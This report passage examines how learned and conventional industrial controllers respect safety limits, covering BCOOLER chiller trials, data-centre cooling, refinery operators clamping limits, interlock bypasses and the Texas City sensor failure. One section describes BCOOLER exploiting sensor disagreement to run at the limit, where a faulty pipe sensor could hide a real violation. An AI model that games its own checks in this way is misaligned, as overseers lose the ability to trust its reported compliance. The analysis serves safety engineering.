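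A margin of one standard deviation is fairly thin. If σ described the true uncertainty and the errors followed a normal distribution, the candidate that passed would still have about a 9 per cent chance of exceeding 45°F, and a candidate exactly at the edge of the rule would have a 16 per cent chance. σ also measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ, so it can be small even when flawed training data has led all ten to the same wrong prediction.

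Luo and colleagues designed BCOOLER to satisfy the state constraints if its predictions are correct, but they do not claim a fixed probability of staying within the limits. They considered the usual alternatives, but found it very hard to get managers to assign a penalty to each kind of violation, and impossible to guarantee that future sensor readings would stay within a limit. The compromise was reasonable because a small amount of violation was acceptable at these sites.

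The program usually chose the surviving candidate with the lowest total of predicted energy use plus one standard deviation, which favours commands with well-understood effects. In 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explored instead by subtracting the standard deviation and choosing at random, favouring candidates with better scores.

Suppose command A should use 500 kW, give or take 10, and command B 495 kW, give or take 30. The program would normally choose A, because its highest predicted use is 510 kW, compared with 525 kW for B. When exploring, it would favour B, because its lowest predicted use is 465 kW, compared with 490 kW for A. Both commands have already passed the constraint filter, so the program experiments only with commands predicted to be safe.

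### Predictions that ignored the commands

This filter works only if the predictions depend on the commands, and in early versions they did not. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could fit its records well from the sensor readings alone. Such a network predicts the same water temperature for every candidate, so the filter would accept or reject all 100,000 candidates regardless of their actual effects.

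The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem, because the predictions were accurate for the commands in the records. The engineers therefore wrote a few dozen tests based on what they knew about chiller plants. For example, the records showed that two chillers use more power than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (700 kW of heat), but less power when it needs 800 tons. A test took a moment from the records, changed only the number of chillers, and compared the change in the prediction with the expected change. The average result over the tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

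To make the model pass these tests, the engineers restricted each group of predictions to inputs that should matter for it. They also stopped training on the rule-based controller's records, although there were about ten times as many of them as of BCOOLER's own. A smaller set of records with varied commands can be more useful for a safety filter than years of records from steady operation.

BCOOLER retrained every day on the newest data. This helped it follow changes in the plant, but it meant that no version ran long enough to build up its own safety record.

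The engineers used hand-written rules, based on expert advice and past data, instead of the networks to decide how many chillers to run. To protect the chillers, one constraint barred them from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching off a chiller, the controller would have to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A command could therefore pass every check and leave the plant short of cooling an hour later. The engineers also did not let the networks choose the order in which the chillers took turns, because the constraints on that order extended over several weeks.

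### Results at two sites

The trials alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. The team left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This comparison is better evidence than one with past years, because both controllers ran the same equipment in nearly the same weather. The saving would probably be larger at an ordinary plant, since engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials.

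The savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand. When the equipment ran close to full capacity, BCOOLER had fewer ways of cooling the building to choose from. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so savings over a whole year could differ, particularly in a hot climate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* rightly calls the trials two live experiments rather than a broad or lasting rollout.

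For one site, the team also published how often each controller satisfied each state constraint. BCOOLER satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

The comparison suggests that BCOOLER was about as safe as the building's existing system, at least for common and minor violations. Without the second controller, these violations would have looked like failures of machine learning. Each controller ran each site for only about 45 days, too short to compare them on rare and serious violations.

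### Limits that nobody had written down before

The site managers could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in a form a computer could check. The 83 constraints came from long discussions between the managers, Trane and the developers, who also drew on their earlier work.

Some limits were complicated even when everybody agreed on them. One had the form

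t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the manager. This looks like a limit that slides along a straight line as conditions change. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the sliding value falls from 48°F on a 60°F day to 42°F on an 80°F day. At 70°F outdoors it is 45°F, and the added 3 degrees make the limit 48°F, unless the fixed maximum h₃ is lower. A manager who adjusts one of these values for a good reason may not see how it affects the whole expression.

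The team also found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. If an upper limit is 45°F but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 10°C (50°F) is over the limit but gives a reading of 10, which seems well below it. The constraint would never have any effect, and every check would pass.

During the trials, the constraints sometimes conflicted so that no candidate satisfied them all. Even sensible rules can conflict this way. Suppose one rule requires three chillers on very hot days, and another requires at least 2,000 gallons of water a minute for each running chiller. At one site, the highest permitted flow was 5,400 gallons a minute. Three chillers would need 6,000, so no command would satisfy all the rules on a very hot day, though the conflict would not appear on other days. The engineers had to trace each real conflict to the constraints that caused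 it and ask Trane and the managers which ones the plant needed.

The constraints could also be too strict without eliminating every candidate. The engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, they found that the rule-based controller had taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax the constraints that blocked those actions.

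Relaxing a limit because the old controller routinely exceeded it is sensible but carries a risk. The old controller might have made a certain move only in mild weather, or for a few minutes at a time. A program that searches 100,000 candidates for the one that uses the least energy may make that move whenever it saves energy. The old records show only that the move was harmless under the conditions in which it happened, and the relaxed constraint may allow it under others.

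Missing constraints are harder to find than overly strict ones. Engineers notice when limits conflict, because the program runs out of allowed commands. If somebody forgets a limit, the program keeps working and may even save more energy. Comparing its decisions with the old controller's can also help engineers find a missing limit, if they ask why the old controller never made a particular move.

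### Handing control back

The rule-based controller ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch to allow AI control. The building management system still ran its own safety checks on each command and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if a bug or a conflict between constraints kept it from producing a command. A typical model predictive controller would resolve such a conflict by exceeding a limit, but BCOOLER gave up control instead. This is simpler and leaves less room for error, as long as the fallback controller can handle the situation.

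Trane and the developers could also switch BCOOLER off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. It then stayed off until Trane switched it back on. This gave people time to find out what had gone wrong and prevented control from passing back and forth between the two controllers.

The alternating days made this arrangement stronger than it would be in permanent use. The fallback controller ran the plant every other day, so the staff knew it still worked. In a plant under AI control for years, the fallback's rules could go out of date without anyone noticing. The fallback also sometimes broke the same limits, so switching to it did not guarantee that they would be met. For a building where a brief violation mostly means some discomfort, a familiar controller is probably good enough.

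Luo and colleagues do not report how often control went back to the rules, either automatically or by hand. This count is also missing for Yokkaichi.

### Two thermometers that disagreed by 2°F

Sensor drift gave BCOOLER an opportunity to save energy. Each chiller had a sensor for the water leaving it, and adjusted its cooling until the reading matched its setpoint. The 45°F limit applied to a different sensor, on the common pipe that carried the water to the buildings. The two readings should have been nearly the same, but in one case the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher.

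A chiller with a setpoint of 45°F therefore produced water that measured 43°F in the common pipe. BCOOLER sometimes raised the temperature of this water to the limit. It had learned from the records how the setpoint related to the pipe reading, so it set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading to the 45°F limit.

If the pipe sensor was right, this was harmless, because the water was at 45°F, the constraint held, and BCOOLER had only corrected for a bad thermometer in the chiller. The developers list this behavior among the improvements the program found.

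If the pipe sensor read 2°F too low, the same setting produced water at 47°F, and the constraint would still have appeared satisfied at every check. The developers describe the sensors as miscalibrated but do not say which was wrong, and BCOOLER could not determine this from the difference alone. The margin of one standard deviation would not have helped, because all ten networks had learned to predict the faulty reading.

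If the managers had limited the chiller's setpoint to 45°F, BCOOLER could not have corrected for the difference. With a faulty chiller sensor, the water would have stayed at 43°F, which is safe but wastes energy. With a faulty pipe sensor, the water would have stayed at a true 45°F. An action constraint like this can therefore be a useful backup for a state constraint, even if it reduces the savings.

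Drift can also build up while the controller is running. Suppose the pipe sensor is correct at first, then reads a further 0.1°F too low each month. A controller that always works at the limit will raise the true temperature by the same amount, so after 20 months the water will be 2°F too warm with no recorded violation. A controller with a fixed chiller setpoint would not follow the pipe sensor. Errors in the constrained sensor affect the plant more directly when a controller works closer to its limit.

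Repairing a sensor can cause problems too. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor while the setpoint was 47°F, the water would have warmed to 47°F and broken the limit. The readings would at least have shown this violation, and the automatic fallback could have responded. The networks would then have had to learn the new relationship from about 300 examples a day, while a month of older data contained around 10,000.

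In a building, water that is 2°F too warm might leave the air somewhat humid. The same behaviour would be far more serious if the limit kept a reactor from overheating. Plants with such hazards use redundant sensors and wider margins so that they don't rely on a single reading to judge whether a limit holds.

### Cooling systems in 2025 and 2026

More recent deployments enforce their limits in different ways. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The lead developer of DeepThermal, the combustion system for Chinese power plants, also developed this system. It learned from 15 to 20 months of operating records, without a simulator.

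The air in front of the servers had to stay at or below 25°C. The reward included this limit as a penalty proportional to ln(1 + e^(T − 25)) for a sensor that reads T. The logarithm is about 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C, so the penalty starts below the limit and grows almost in proportion to the excess above it. This formula allows a violation if the energy saving is large enough, so it gives only the weakest of the three levels of guarantee.

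The program sent its commands directly to the cooling units, and Zhan and colleagues describe no filter that checked them against the temperature limit. They smoothed each command by averaging it with the previous four. The program made a decision every five minutes, so a change in its output took 20 minutes to reach the cooling units in full. This prevents sudden jumps but also slows the response to a surge in heat.

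The data centre's operator provided the strongest safeguard by limiting how many units the program controlled. At first the program ran only four of the units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the others. After good results, the operator let it run six, and then all of them. If the program had made a mistake in the early tests, the other units could have compensated for at least part of it.

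Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the team observed no violation, and the cooling units became 14 to 21 per cent more efficient. By the calculation used for Yokkaichi, 2,000 hours without a violation is good evidence that violations happen no more than about once every 670 hours. However, for much of that time the program controlled only some of the units. In the main comparison, it controlled every unit for one day in one room and a little over two days in the other.

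The team tried other methods on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the other learned controllers used less energy but let the air get too warm. Low energy use therefore doesn't show that a learned controller has stayed within its limits, and an operator also needs the temperature record.

Equinix, a data centre company, puts a gateway between its learned controller and the equipment. According to *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026), the controller recommends small changes to the temperature and humidity of the airflow, and the gateway checks each one. If a change would take the site outside its safe range, the gateway blocks it and reports the rejection to the controller, which is meant to avoid similar recommendations in future.

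This feedback should reduce rejections over time, but a decline would not prove that the controller had become more cautious. It could also have learned exactly where the boundary lies and be operating just inside it. That is fine if the boundary is right, but the drift example shows what can happen if a sensor is wrong. Equinix reports saving 900 MWh a year at a site in Frankfurt and improving annual efficiency by 10 per cent at one in Singapore, but it does not report the number of rejections.

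In June 2026, the start-up FLUIX AI (2026) announced results from a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, where its controller runs the cooling within limits set by the operators. The company reports that over several months the agreed service conditions were never breached, and that power usage effectiveness (the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers) fell from 1.36 to 1.27. The data centre has signed a contract to keep the controller running.

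The average saving was only about 17 kW, and it was estimated with a model rather than measured directly. If that figure and the drop of 0.09 in power usage effectiveness describe the same periods, the computers were drawing about 190 kW. At full load, this 2 MW site would have nearly eight times as much heat to remove. Staying within the limits is easier when most of the cooling capacity is idle, and BCOOLER's results suggest that a learned controller has less room to save energy near full capacity. FLUIX AI plans to test its controller at full load at other sites.

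Newer AI computers make the timing harder because their heat output can jump when a large job starts, and a controller that reacts only every five minutes could easily be too late. Jim Gao, who worked on Google's original system, now runs Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for data centres. GeekWire reports that Phaidra has been working with the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data centre operator Applied Digital to test and deploy a method that predicts these heat spikes.

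These deployments are still a small part of the research. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examines 28 studies of data centre control, some of which schedule computing work instead of cooling. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a working facility. The savings are also hard to compare, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published figures may tell operators little about what they could save at their own sites.

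Most operators in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* said they would trust AI to analyse sensor data and predict when equipment needs maintenance, but not to control the equipment.

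## Refinery predictive controllers and the operators who change their limits

Refineries have used model predictive control, which optimises future moves subject to written limits, since the early 1980s. For most of these controllers, engineers move each valve or setpoint in turn, fit a model to the plant's response, and write the objective and limits by hand, rather than having the controller learn by trial and error. This report includes these controllers because they provide the longest record of operators working under formal constraints. Lu (2014), in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control*, put the number installed across all industries at close to 10,000.

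Some suppliers now sell AI-based predictive controllers. Buenemann's *AI first optimization and control* summarises a white paper about them by the American refiners' association and one of these suppliers. The white paper covers explainability, retraining and how to introduce the controllers to staff, all of which have also caused trouble with conventional controllers.

### Who may change a limit

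A refinery controller sets manipulated variables, such as a flow, and through them influences controlled variables, such as the purity of a product. Both have upper and lower limits. Limits on manipulated variables are action constraints, and limits on controlled variables are state constraints. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that the controller never breaks a limit on a manipulated variable. If it cannot satisfy every limit on the controlled variables, it gives up the least important limits first, in an order that engineers have set.

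At most plants, operators can change both kinds of limit while the controller is running. They can also drop a non-critical variable from the calculation or switch the whole controller off. When it is off, the simpler PID controllers underneath keep running on their own. Elnawawi and colleagues note that the process industries give operators a great deal of autonomy and want them to be able to switch off a controller that behaves erratically.

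### How a controller runs out of room

In *Switching off*, Howard Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, describes being called in to look at an optimiser that had been off for quite a while. It coordinated several controllers on a refinery's catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. He says nearly all of the basic controllers were at a limit. Operators had gradually clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the optimiser could adjust, along with many of the quantities it had to keep in range, which on such a unit can include product analyses and valve positions. This left the optimiser with no freedom, which Boder says is the most common problem he has seen with these controllers.

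Nobody has to intend this result. Boder's own illustration is a distillation column with two manipulated variables, the temperature at the top and the flow through the reboiler, which heats the bottom. Some invented numbers show how the room can disappear. Let the top temperature T range from 100 to 115 °C and the reboiler flow F from 20 to 30 tonnes an hour. Each extra degree earns $40 an hour, because more product leaves at the top, and each extra tonne of flow costs $20 an hour. The product may contain at most 2 per cent impurity, and

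impurity (in per cent) = 2 + 0.1(T − 105) − 0.1(F − 25)

The impurity stays within its limit as long as T is no more than F + 80. Raising the temperature by one degree and the flow by one tonne leaves the impurity unchanged and earns a net $20 an hour. The controller therefore raises both until the flow reaches its maximum of 30 tonnes, with the temperature at 110 °C.

One night, an operator worried about the top of the column narrows the temperature range to 103–105 °C. The extra flow no longer earns anything, so the controller cuts it from 30 tonnes to 25. The next shift sees a large drop in a flow that nobody had changed, and narrows its range to 24–26 tonnes to prevent another. A week later, somebody notices that the column runs steadily at 105 °C and 25 tonnes, and sets the upper and lower limits of each variable to those values. The controller can no longer move either variable, though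 the control room display still shows it as on. The one operating point it is allowed earns $100 an hour less than the original, or $876,000 less over a year.

The last step can also put the product out of specification. If the feed gets worse and adds 0.2 percentage points of impurity, a controller with the ranges 103–105 °C and 24–26 tonnes could move to 104 °C and 26 tonnes and keep the impurity at 2 per cent. A controller held to the single point cannot adjust, so the impurity rises to 2.2 per cent. Action constraints that are too tight can make a state constraint impossible to satisfy.

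Operators set many clamps as sensible temporary measures, for example when an instrument is faulty. Elnawawi and colleagues note that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may forget to restore the limit. Each variable clamped by mistake can remove one of the controller's degrees of freedom. The controller may then make unwanted moves, such as cutting the feed to the whole unit.

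*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding limits that operators have tightened and forgotten. It compares the limits operators have set with those in the controller's documentation. The team, which includes an employee of the Slovak refiner Slovnaft, tested the tool on 48 hours of data from the main column of a catalytic cracker. At one point in the data, three limits were tighter than documented and were reducing profit. An operator had lowered one of them from 369 to 368 and restored it after 12 hours. The team recommended that engineers investigate the other two.

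The tool ranks limits by their shadow price, the gain from relaxing a limit by one unit. In the invented example, after the first clamp, raising the temperature limit from 105 to 106 °C is worth $20 an hour. The gain stops at 110 °C, where the flow reaches its own maximum, so a shadow price is only reliable for small changes. The refinery uses this procedure. The ranking shows what a clamp costs, but someone still has to ask the operators whether the reason for it still applies.

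### Why operators switch controllers off

Sudden moves like the drop in reboiler flow make operators distrust a controller. The most profitable point usually lies at a corner of the permitted region, so a small change to one limit can shift it to a different corner and change which variable the controller uses to hold each limit. In the example, the controller used the temperature to hold the impurity at 2 per cent until the first clamp, then used the flow. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, warn that operators who cannot find out why the program is cutting the feed rate may switch off the entire controller.

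It can take an operator a long time to find out which limit caused an unexpected move by the controller. At the Burnaby refinery in Canada, where Siang works, the controller for the catalytic cracker has more than 100 variables. Each has a measurement, a target and two limits, which makes over 400 lines to plot. Siang and O'Connor propose splitting each shadow price among the variables that are still free to move, then matching every active limit with the variable that does most to enforce it. An operator could then look up the limit responsible for the move.

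Faults in larger controllers are harder to find and more disruptive. Boder has seen that operators sometimes switch off an entire large controller instead of isolating the faulty part. He recommends smaller controllers, or large ones divided into parts that operators can switch off separately.

Operators are sometimes right to change a limit because the controller is missing a constraint. Either nobody wrote the constraint down, or it involves a quantity that didn't matter before. Boder recommends asking several shift operators during the design how they run the unit by hand, which limits they watch and what they do when one gets close. This should catch many missing constraints, but not those that matter only once an optimiser runs the plant harder than people did.

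The model can also become less accurate as the plant changes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) notes that a fouled heat exchanger can degrade a model, after which the controller reacts too strongly or too late. A controller that engineers tuned for maximum output may also behave poorly when demand falls and the goal becomes minimising costs, because it then operates at a combination of limits that nobody tested. By then, the engineers who commissioned it have often moved to another project.

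Poor training is the easiest cause to fix. An operator may return from a long break, or come in from outdoor work to cover a shift, and find an unfamiliar program moving the valves. Boder thinks it is quite reasonable for the operator to switch it off. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* describes similar behaviour in another industry, among operators used to single-loop controllers. The review (2025) also describes the opposite error of trusting automation beyond its abilities.

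Even trained operators may go back to their old habits within months, and people sometimes blame the controller unfairly for an incident, according to *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013). Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves, and Boder compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control.

### How often the controllers are on

The best-known public figures on how much of the time advanced controllers are switched on are about twenty years old. Oil & Gas Journal cited a Shell survey in which the average was 86 per cent, and a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon in which it was 77 per cent.

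The same article estimated that 25 per cent of controllers fail within months, and another 40 per cent within about three years for lack of support and monitoring. These figures are hard to reconcile with the uptime surveys, unless plants restart many of the failed controllers or stop counting them. The article also introduced a second part about monitoring software, so its estimates for unmonitored controllers deserve some caution.

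Newer public figures are hard to find. Solomon's *PCS Study Value and Participation Grow with Client and Partner Feedback* describes a continuing study of control systems that includes advanced process control, but the firm keeps its comparison data proprietary. The *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025), from the trade publisher PTQ, includes a complaint that refiners still often underuse these tools or turn them off when drift occurs, but it gives no percentage. The problem has evidently persisted through two decades of software improvements, but nobody outside the industry can easily tell whether it has shrunk.

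Uptime is also a poor measure of whether a controller is doing anything, because the controller on the column with one permitted point would have 100 per cent uptime. A plant would learn more by also recording how many variables are free to move and how far the current limits are from the documented ones.

### Free limits or locked limits

One remedy for clamping is to lock the limits. According to Boder, most plants let operators change limits and drop non-critical variables, but a few lock many of the limits, so that operators can change only the essential ones and switch the controller on or off.

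The case for locking the limits is that it stops operators from narrowing them until the controller is useless, and it makes problems visible. An operator who dislikes what the controller is doing has to switch it off, which forces the engineers to deal with the cause. Narrowed limits can hide the same problem for months. The case for letting operators change the limits is that operators have information the controller lacks, such as that a meter has just become unreliable. Boder also thinks that locking may discourage good operators from thinking creatively about which limits matter.

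If the limits are locked, an operator who wants to hold one doubtful flow steady for a few hours may have to turn off the whole controller. Locking works best with small controllers and engineers who respond quickly. At a plant where engineers take two weeks to get to a fault, letting operators change the limits is probably better, because a partly clamped controller is still useful.

A plant could also treat tightening and relaxing a limit differently. Operators usually tighten limits, but Vargan and colleagues note that they sometimes relax them, which brings the plant closer to its physical limits. A sensible compromise might be to require an engineer's approval to relax a limit but let operators tighten one for a single shift. The limit would then return to its documented value unless somebody renewed the change. Tightening would still need some care, as the impurity example shows.

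### Defeated guards and bypassed interlocks

Clamping a controller leaves the plant's protection in place. If the column gets too hot, the interlocks still act, whether the controller is free, clamped or off. Bypassing removes that protection, for example by wedging a guard switch or overriding an interlock. Clamping also reduces the plant's earnings, which somebody may eventually notice, whereas a plant with a bypassed interlock can run as well as before, or better, until conditions arise that should trip the interlock.

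German accident insurers have surveyed how often people defeat the safeguards on factory machines. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. Respondents estimated that almost 37 per cent of the safeguards on metalworking machines were defeated, permanently or temporarily. They attributed nearly a quarter of workplace accidents to this, and thought that about a third of companies tolerated it. Of the reasons they gave, 43 per cent concerned saving time or raising output. In a more detailed survey of 202 machines, 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem.

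The insurers' umbrella body repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents estimated that 27.2 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, including 10 per cent where the safeguard was permanently out of action. This is lower than the first survey's figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the first survey counted safeguards in metalworking and the second counted machines in every sector. In wood and metal processing, the new figure was 39.6 per cent. Both surveys rely on estimates, and the second recruited partly through social media, so they are better evidence that the practice is common than of any trend.

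Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63 per cent) as the time when people defeat safeguards, followed by setting up and repair. These jobs often require someone to watch a moving part closely, which a closed guard prevents. Hofmann (2022), writing with the insurers in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most cases to safeguards that don't fit the way people have to operate the machine. Light barriers and similar devices get in the way less than movable guards and were defeated much less often.

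Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, 37 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by one, compared with 18 per cent elsewhere. Some of this gap may arise because people who know about defeated safeguards also hear about the accidents, but it is plausible that managers' tolerance leads to more accidents.

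Process plants cannot ban bypasses altogether. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* lists start-up, testing and replacing faulty instruments among the reasons for them. The industry therefore tries to control who makes them and how long they last. A rule from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP requires workers to get authorisation before they override or disable a safety control, and BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024) reproduces it.

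IEC 61511, the international standard for interlocks in process plants, requires a plant to define the maximum time that an interlock may be bypassed for repair or testing. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has contributed to the American committee on the subject since 1994, says this time should match the one used in the interlock's reliability calculation. A common value is 72 hours. Marszal says it comes from the working week, because it allows the repair of a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon to wait for Monday's day shift.

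Limiting how long an interlock can be bypassed makes it much more likely to act when needed. Suppose an interlock fails on one demand in a hundred, and a demand is equally likely at any hour of the year. One 72-hour bypass a year disables it for 0.8 per cent of the time, so the chance that it does not act when needed rises from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. If someone forgets to remove the bypass and it lasts 30 days, the chance is about 9 per cent.

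The standard also requires compensating measures during a bypass. If no second device does the same job, the plant usually assigns a person, with written instructions on which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. If that person fails one time in ten, the chance of failure with the 30-day bypass would be 1.7 per cent instead of 9. Marszal stresses that the plant must first check whether a person could react in time, because for some hazards nobody could.

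Engineers can also bypass an interlock in software by "forcing" a signal, which fixes its value regardless of what the sensors measure. If they force the combined result of three sensors to its normal value, that result can no longer trigger a shutdown. Marszal recalls that forcing was once strictly forbidden. He reads the current standard as allowing it for maintenance, with a written procedure and controlled access, but never to keep production running.

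## The Texas City tower and sensors that read wrong

Even an interlock that nobody has bypassed relies on sensor readings, as does every controller and safety filter. If a reading is wrong, the plant can exceed a limit while appearing to stay within it. This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005, when a distillation tower overflowed during start-up. The resulting explosion and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. No learned controller was involved, as operators were setting the valves through an ordinary computerised control system.

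### A reading that fell while the tower filled

The tower was 52 m tall, but its level transmitter covered only a span of about 1.5 m near the bottom. The US Chemical Safety Board later calculated the true level, and CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives these figures for the last two hours:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level shown | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
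| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The tower overflowed at 1:14 p.m., and the vapour exploded six minutes later.

The transmitter measured the upward force of the liquid on a body hanging in it. This force grows as the liquid rises along the body, but once the body is completely submerged, the reading depends only on the liquid's density. In tests after the accident, the submerged body gave a reading of 100 per cent in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. The reading fell during the accident because the liquid was getting hotter and therefore less dense. By the time the tower overflowed, the density at its base was down to about 0.55, and 0.55 divided by 0.705 is 78 per cent, the final reading in the table.

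The transmitter was calibrated for the wrong liquid. Its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process, and technicians did not normally receive these sheets.

The operator expected the level to drop when the tower warmed up, as it had in earlier start-ups, and believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. A safety filter that kept the reading below 100 per cent would also have treated the tower as safe. It would have calculated a growing margin between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., because the reading fell from 97 to 79 per cent while the tower filled.

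A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at 2.4 m. It had already failed to sound during the night, when the previous shift filled the tower to about 4 m. The transmitter's alarm went off at 3:09 a.m., but nobody noticed that the separate one stayed silent. CSB found worn and misaligned parts inside the silent alarm. Staff had reported the fault several times in two years, and the plant had closed several of the work orders. Maintenance workers said nobody had completed the repairs. During the day, the operator took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

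### How plants catch a wrong reading

The separate alarm was a reasonable precaution, since a second sensor can act when the first one is wrong. Plants with serious hazards often install three sensors, with an interlock that acts when any two readings pass the limit, an arrangement called two-out-of-three voting. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being dead when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two are dead is about 0.03 per cent. Voting also prevents one faulty sensor from shutting the plant down needlessly.

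Independence matters even more among the three sensors than among layers of protection. If one sensor failure in twenty has a cause that disables all three, these shared failures add 0.05 per cent, more than all the independent failures together.

Voting exposes drift in one sensor, because its reading moves away from the other two, but not drift that all three share. Three transmitters of the Texas City type, calibrated from the same 1975 data sheet, would all have read 78 per cent. Mixing sensor types gives better protection. A radar gauge, for instance, times a reflection from the liquid's surface, so a change in density has little effect on its reading.

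Plants also schedule proof tests, in which technicians deliberately trigger a safety device. Suppose an alarm fails once in 20 years on average, and nothing reveals the failure until the next test. With a test every year, the alarm is not working about 2.5 per cent of the time. Testing every six months halves that.

A proof test misses faults in functions it doesn't exercise. Another alarm at Texas City, on the drum that received liquid from the relief valves, had a hole in its float. Technicians tested this alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which could trigger the alarm even with the hole. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have shown that the float no longer floated.

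Unlike voting, a proof test can catch slow drift that all the sensors share, because it compares them with something outside the group, such as a known liquid level. But drift goes undetected until the next test. The reference also has to be right. For example, recalibrating three transmitters from the 1975 data sheet would have given all three the same error again.

Between tests, a plant can compare related measurements. At 10:10 a.m., about 20,000 barrels a day were flowing into the Texas City tower, and the control system showed 4,100 flowing out. CSB concluded that probably nothing flowed out until 12:59 p.m. If both readings had stayed the same until then, a running comparison would have shown nearly 1,900 barrels building up in the tower, even with the false outflow reading, which was incompatible with a falling level. But the two flows were on different screens, and the control system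 did not calculate the difference.

Flow meters and level sensors tend to fail for different reasons, so this comparison can catch an error common to all the level sensors. It detects a fast overfill much better than slow drift. At this feed rate, a 1 per cent flow meter error produces a false gain or loss of 200 barrels a day, which could easily hide a level reading that drifts by a few millimetres a day.

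### Subtracting the possible error

A safety filter can also allow for sensor error in its own calculation. Take the robot approaching a person, with its speed cap of

v ≤ a(d − 0.5)

where d is the true distance in metres, 0.5 is the permitted minimum and a is 1 per second. The filter doesn't know d. It has only a reading, d̂, so the cap it actually applies is a(d̂ − 0.5). That is why a sensor that over-reads by 0.3 m lets the robot come within 0.2 m.

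Now let the filter subtract an error bound e from every reading:

v ≤ a(d̂ − e − 0.5)

If the sensor over-reads by no more than e, then d̂ − e is never greater than d, so the new cap is never higher than the cap for a perfect sensor. The original guarantee therefore holds for the true distance. With e = 0.3 m, the robot in the example gets no closer than a reading of 0.8 m, which means a true distance of at least 0.5 m. If the sensor over-reads by 0.4 m, the true distance can fall to 0.4 m, which breaks the guarantee.

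The bound lowers the speed cap by a × e, or 0.3 m/s, at every reading, so the cap falls from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s at 2 m and from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s at 1 m. The lower cap applies even when the sensor is accurate. Driving at the cap with a perfect sensor, the robot would take 1.8 seconds instead of 1.1 to get from 2 m to 1 m. It could never come closer than 0.8 m, so it could no longer hand over a part at 0.6 m.

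*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, a paper from 2020, extends this idea to more complicated machines. It requires a command that is safe for every true state consistent with the estimated one. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, give the amount by which the filter must tighten the barrier condition as

e(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖)

The three constants describe how quickly parts of the condition change with the state. L₁ is for the machine's motion without any command, L₂ for the permitted rate of approach, and L₃ for the effect of the command u. For the robot above, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is a, so the margin is again a × e. L₃ is positive when a command's effect depends on the machine's position, and a more forceful command then needs a larger margin. If e is large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

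### Tests on robots

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested such a filter in simulation and on a Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera (*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2021). But most work on barrier functions still assumes that the filter knows the true state, according to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025).

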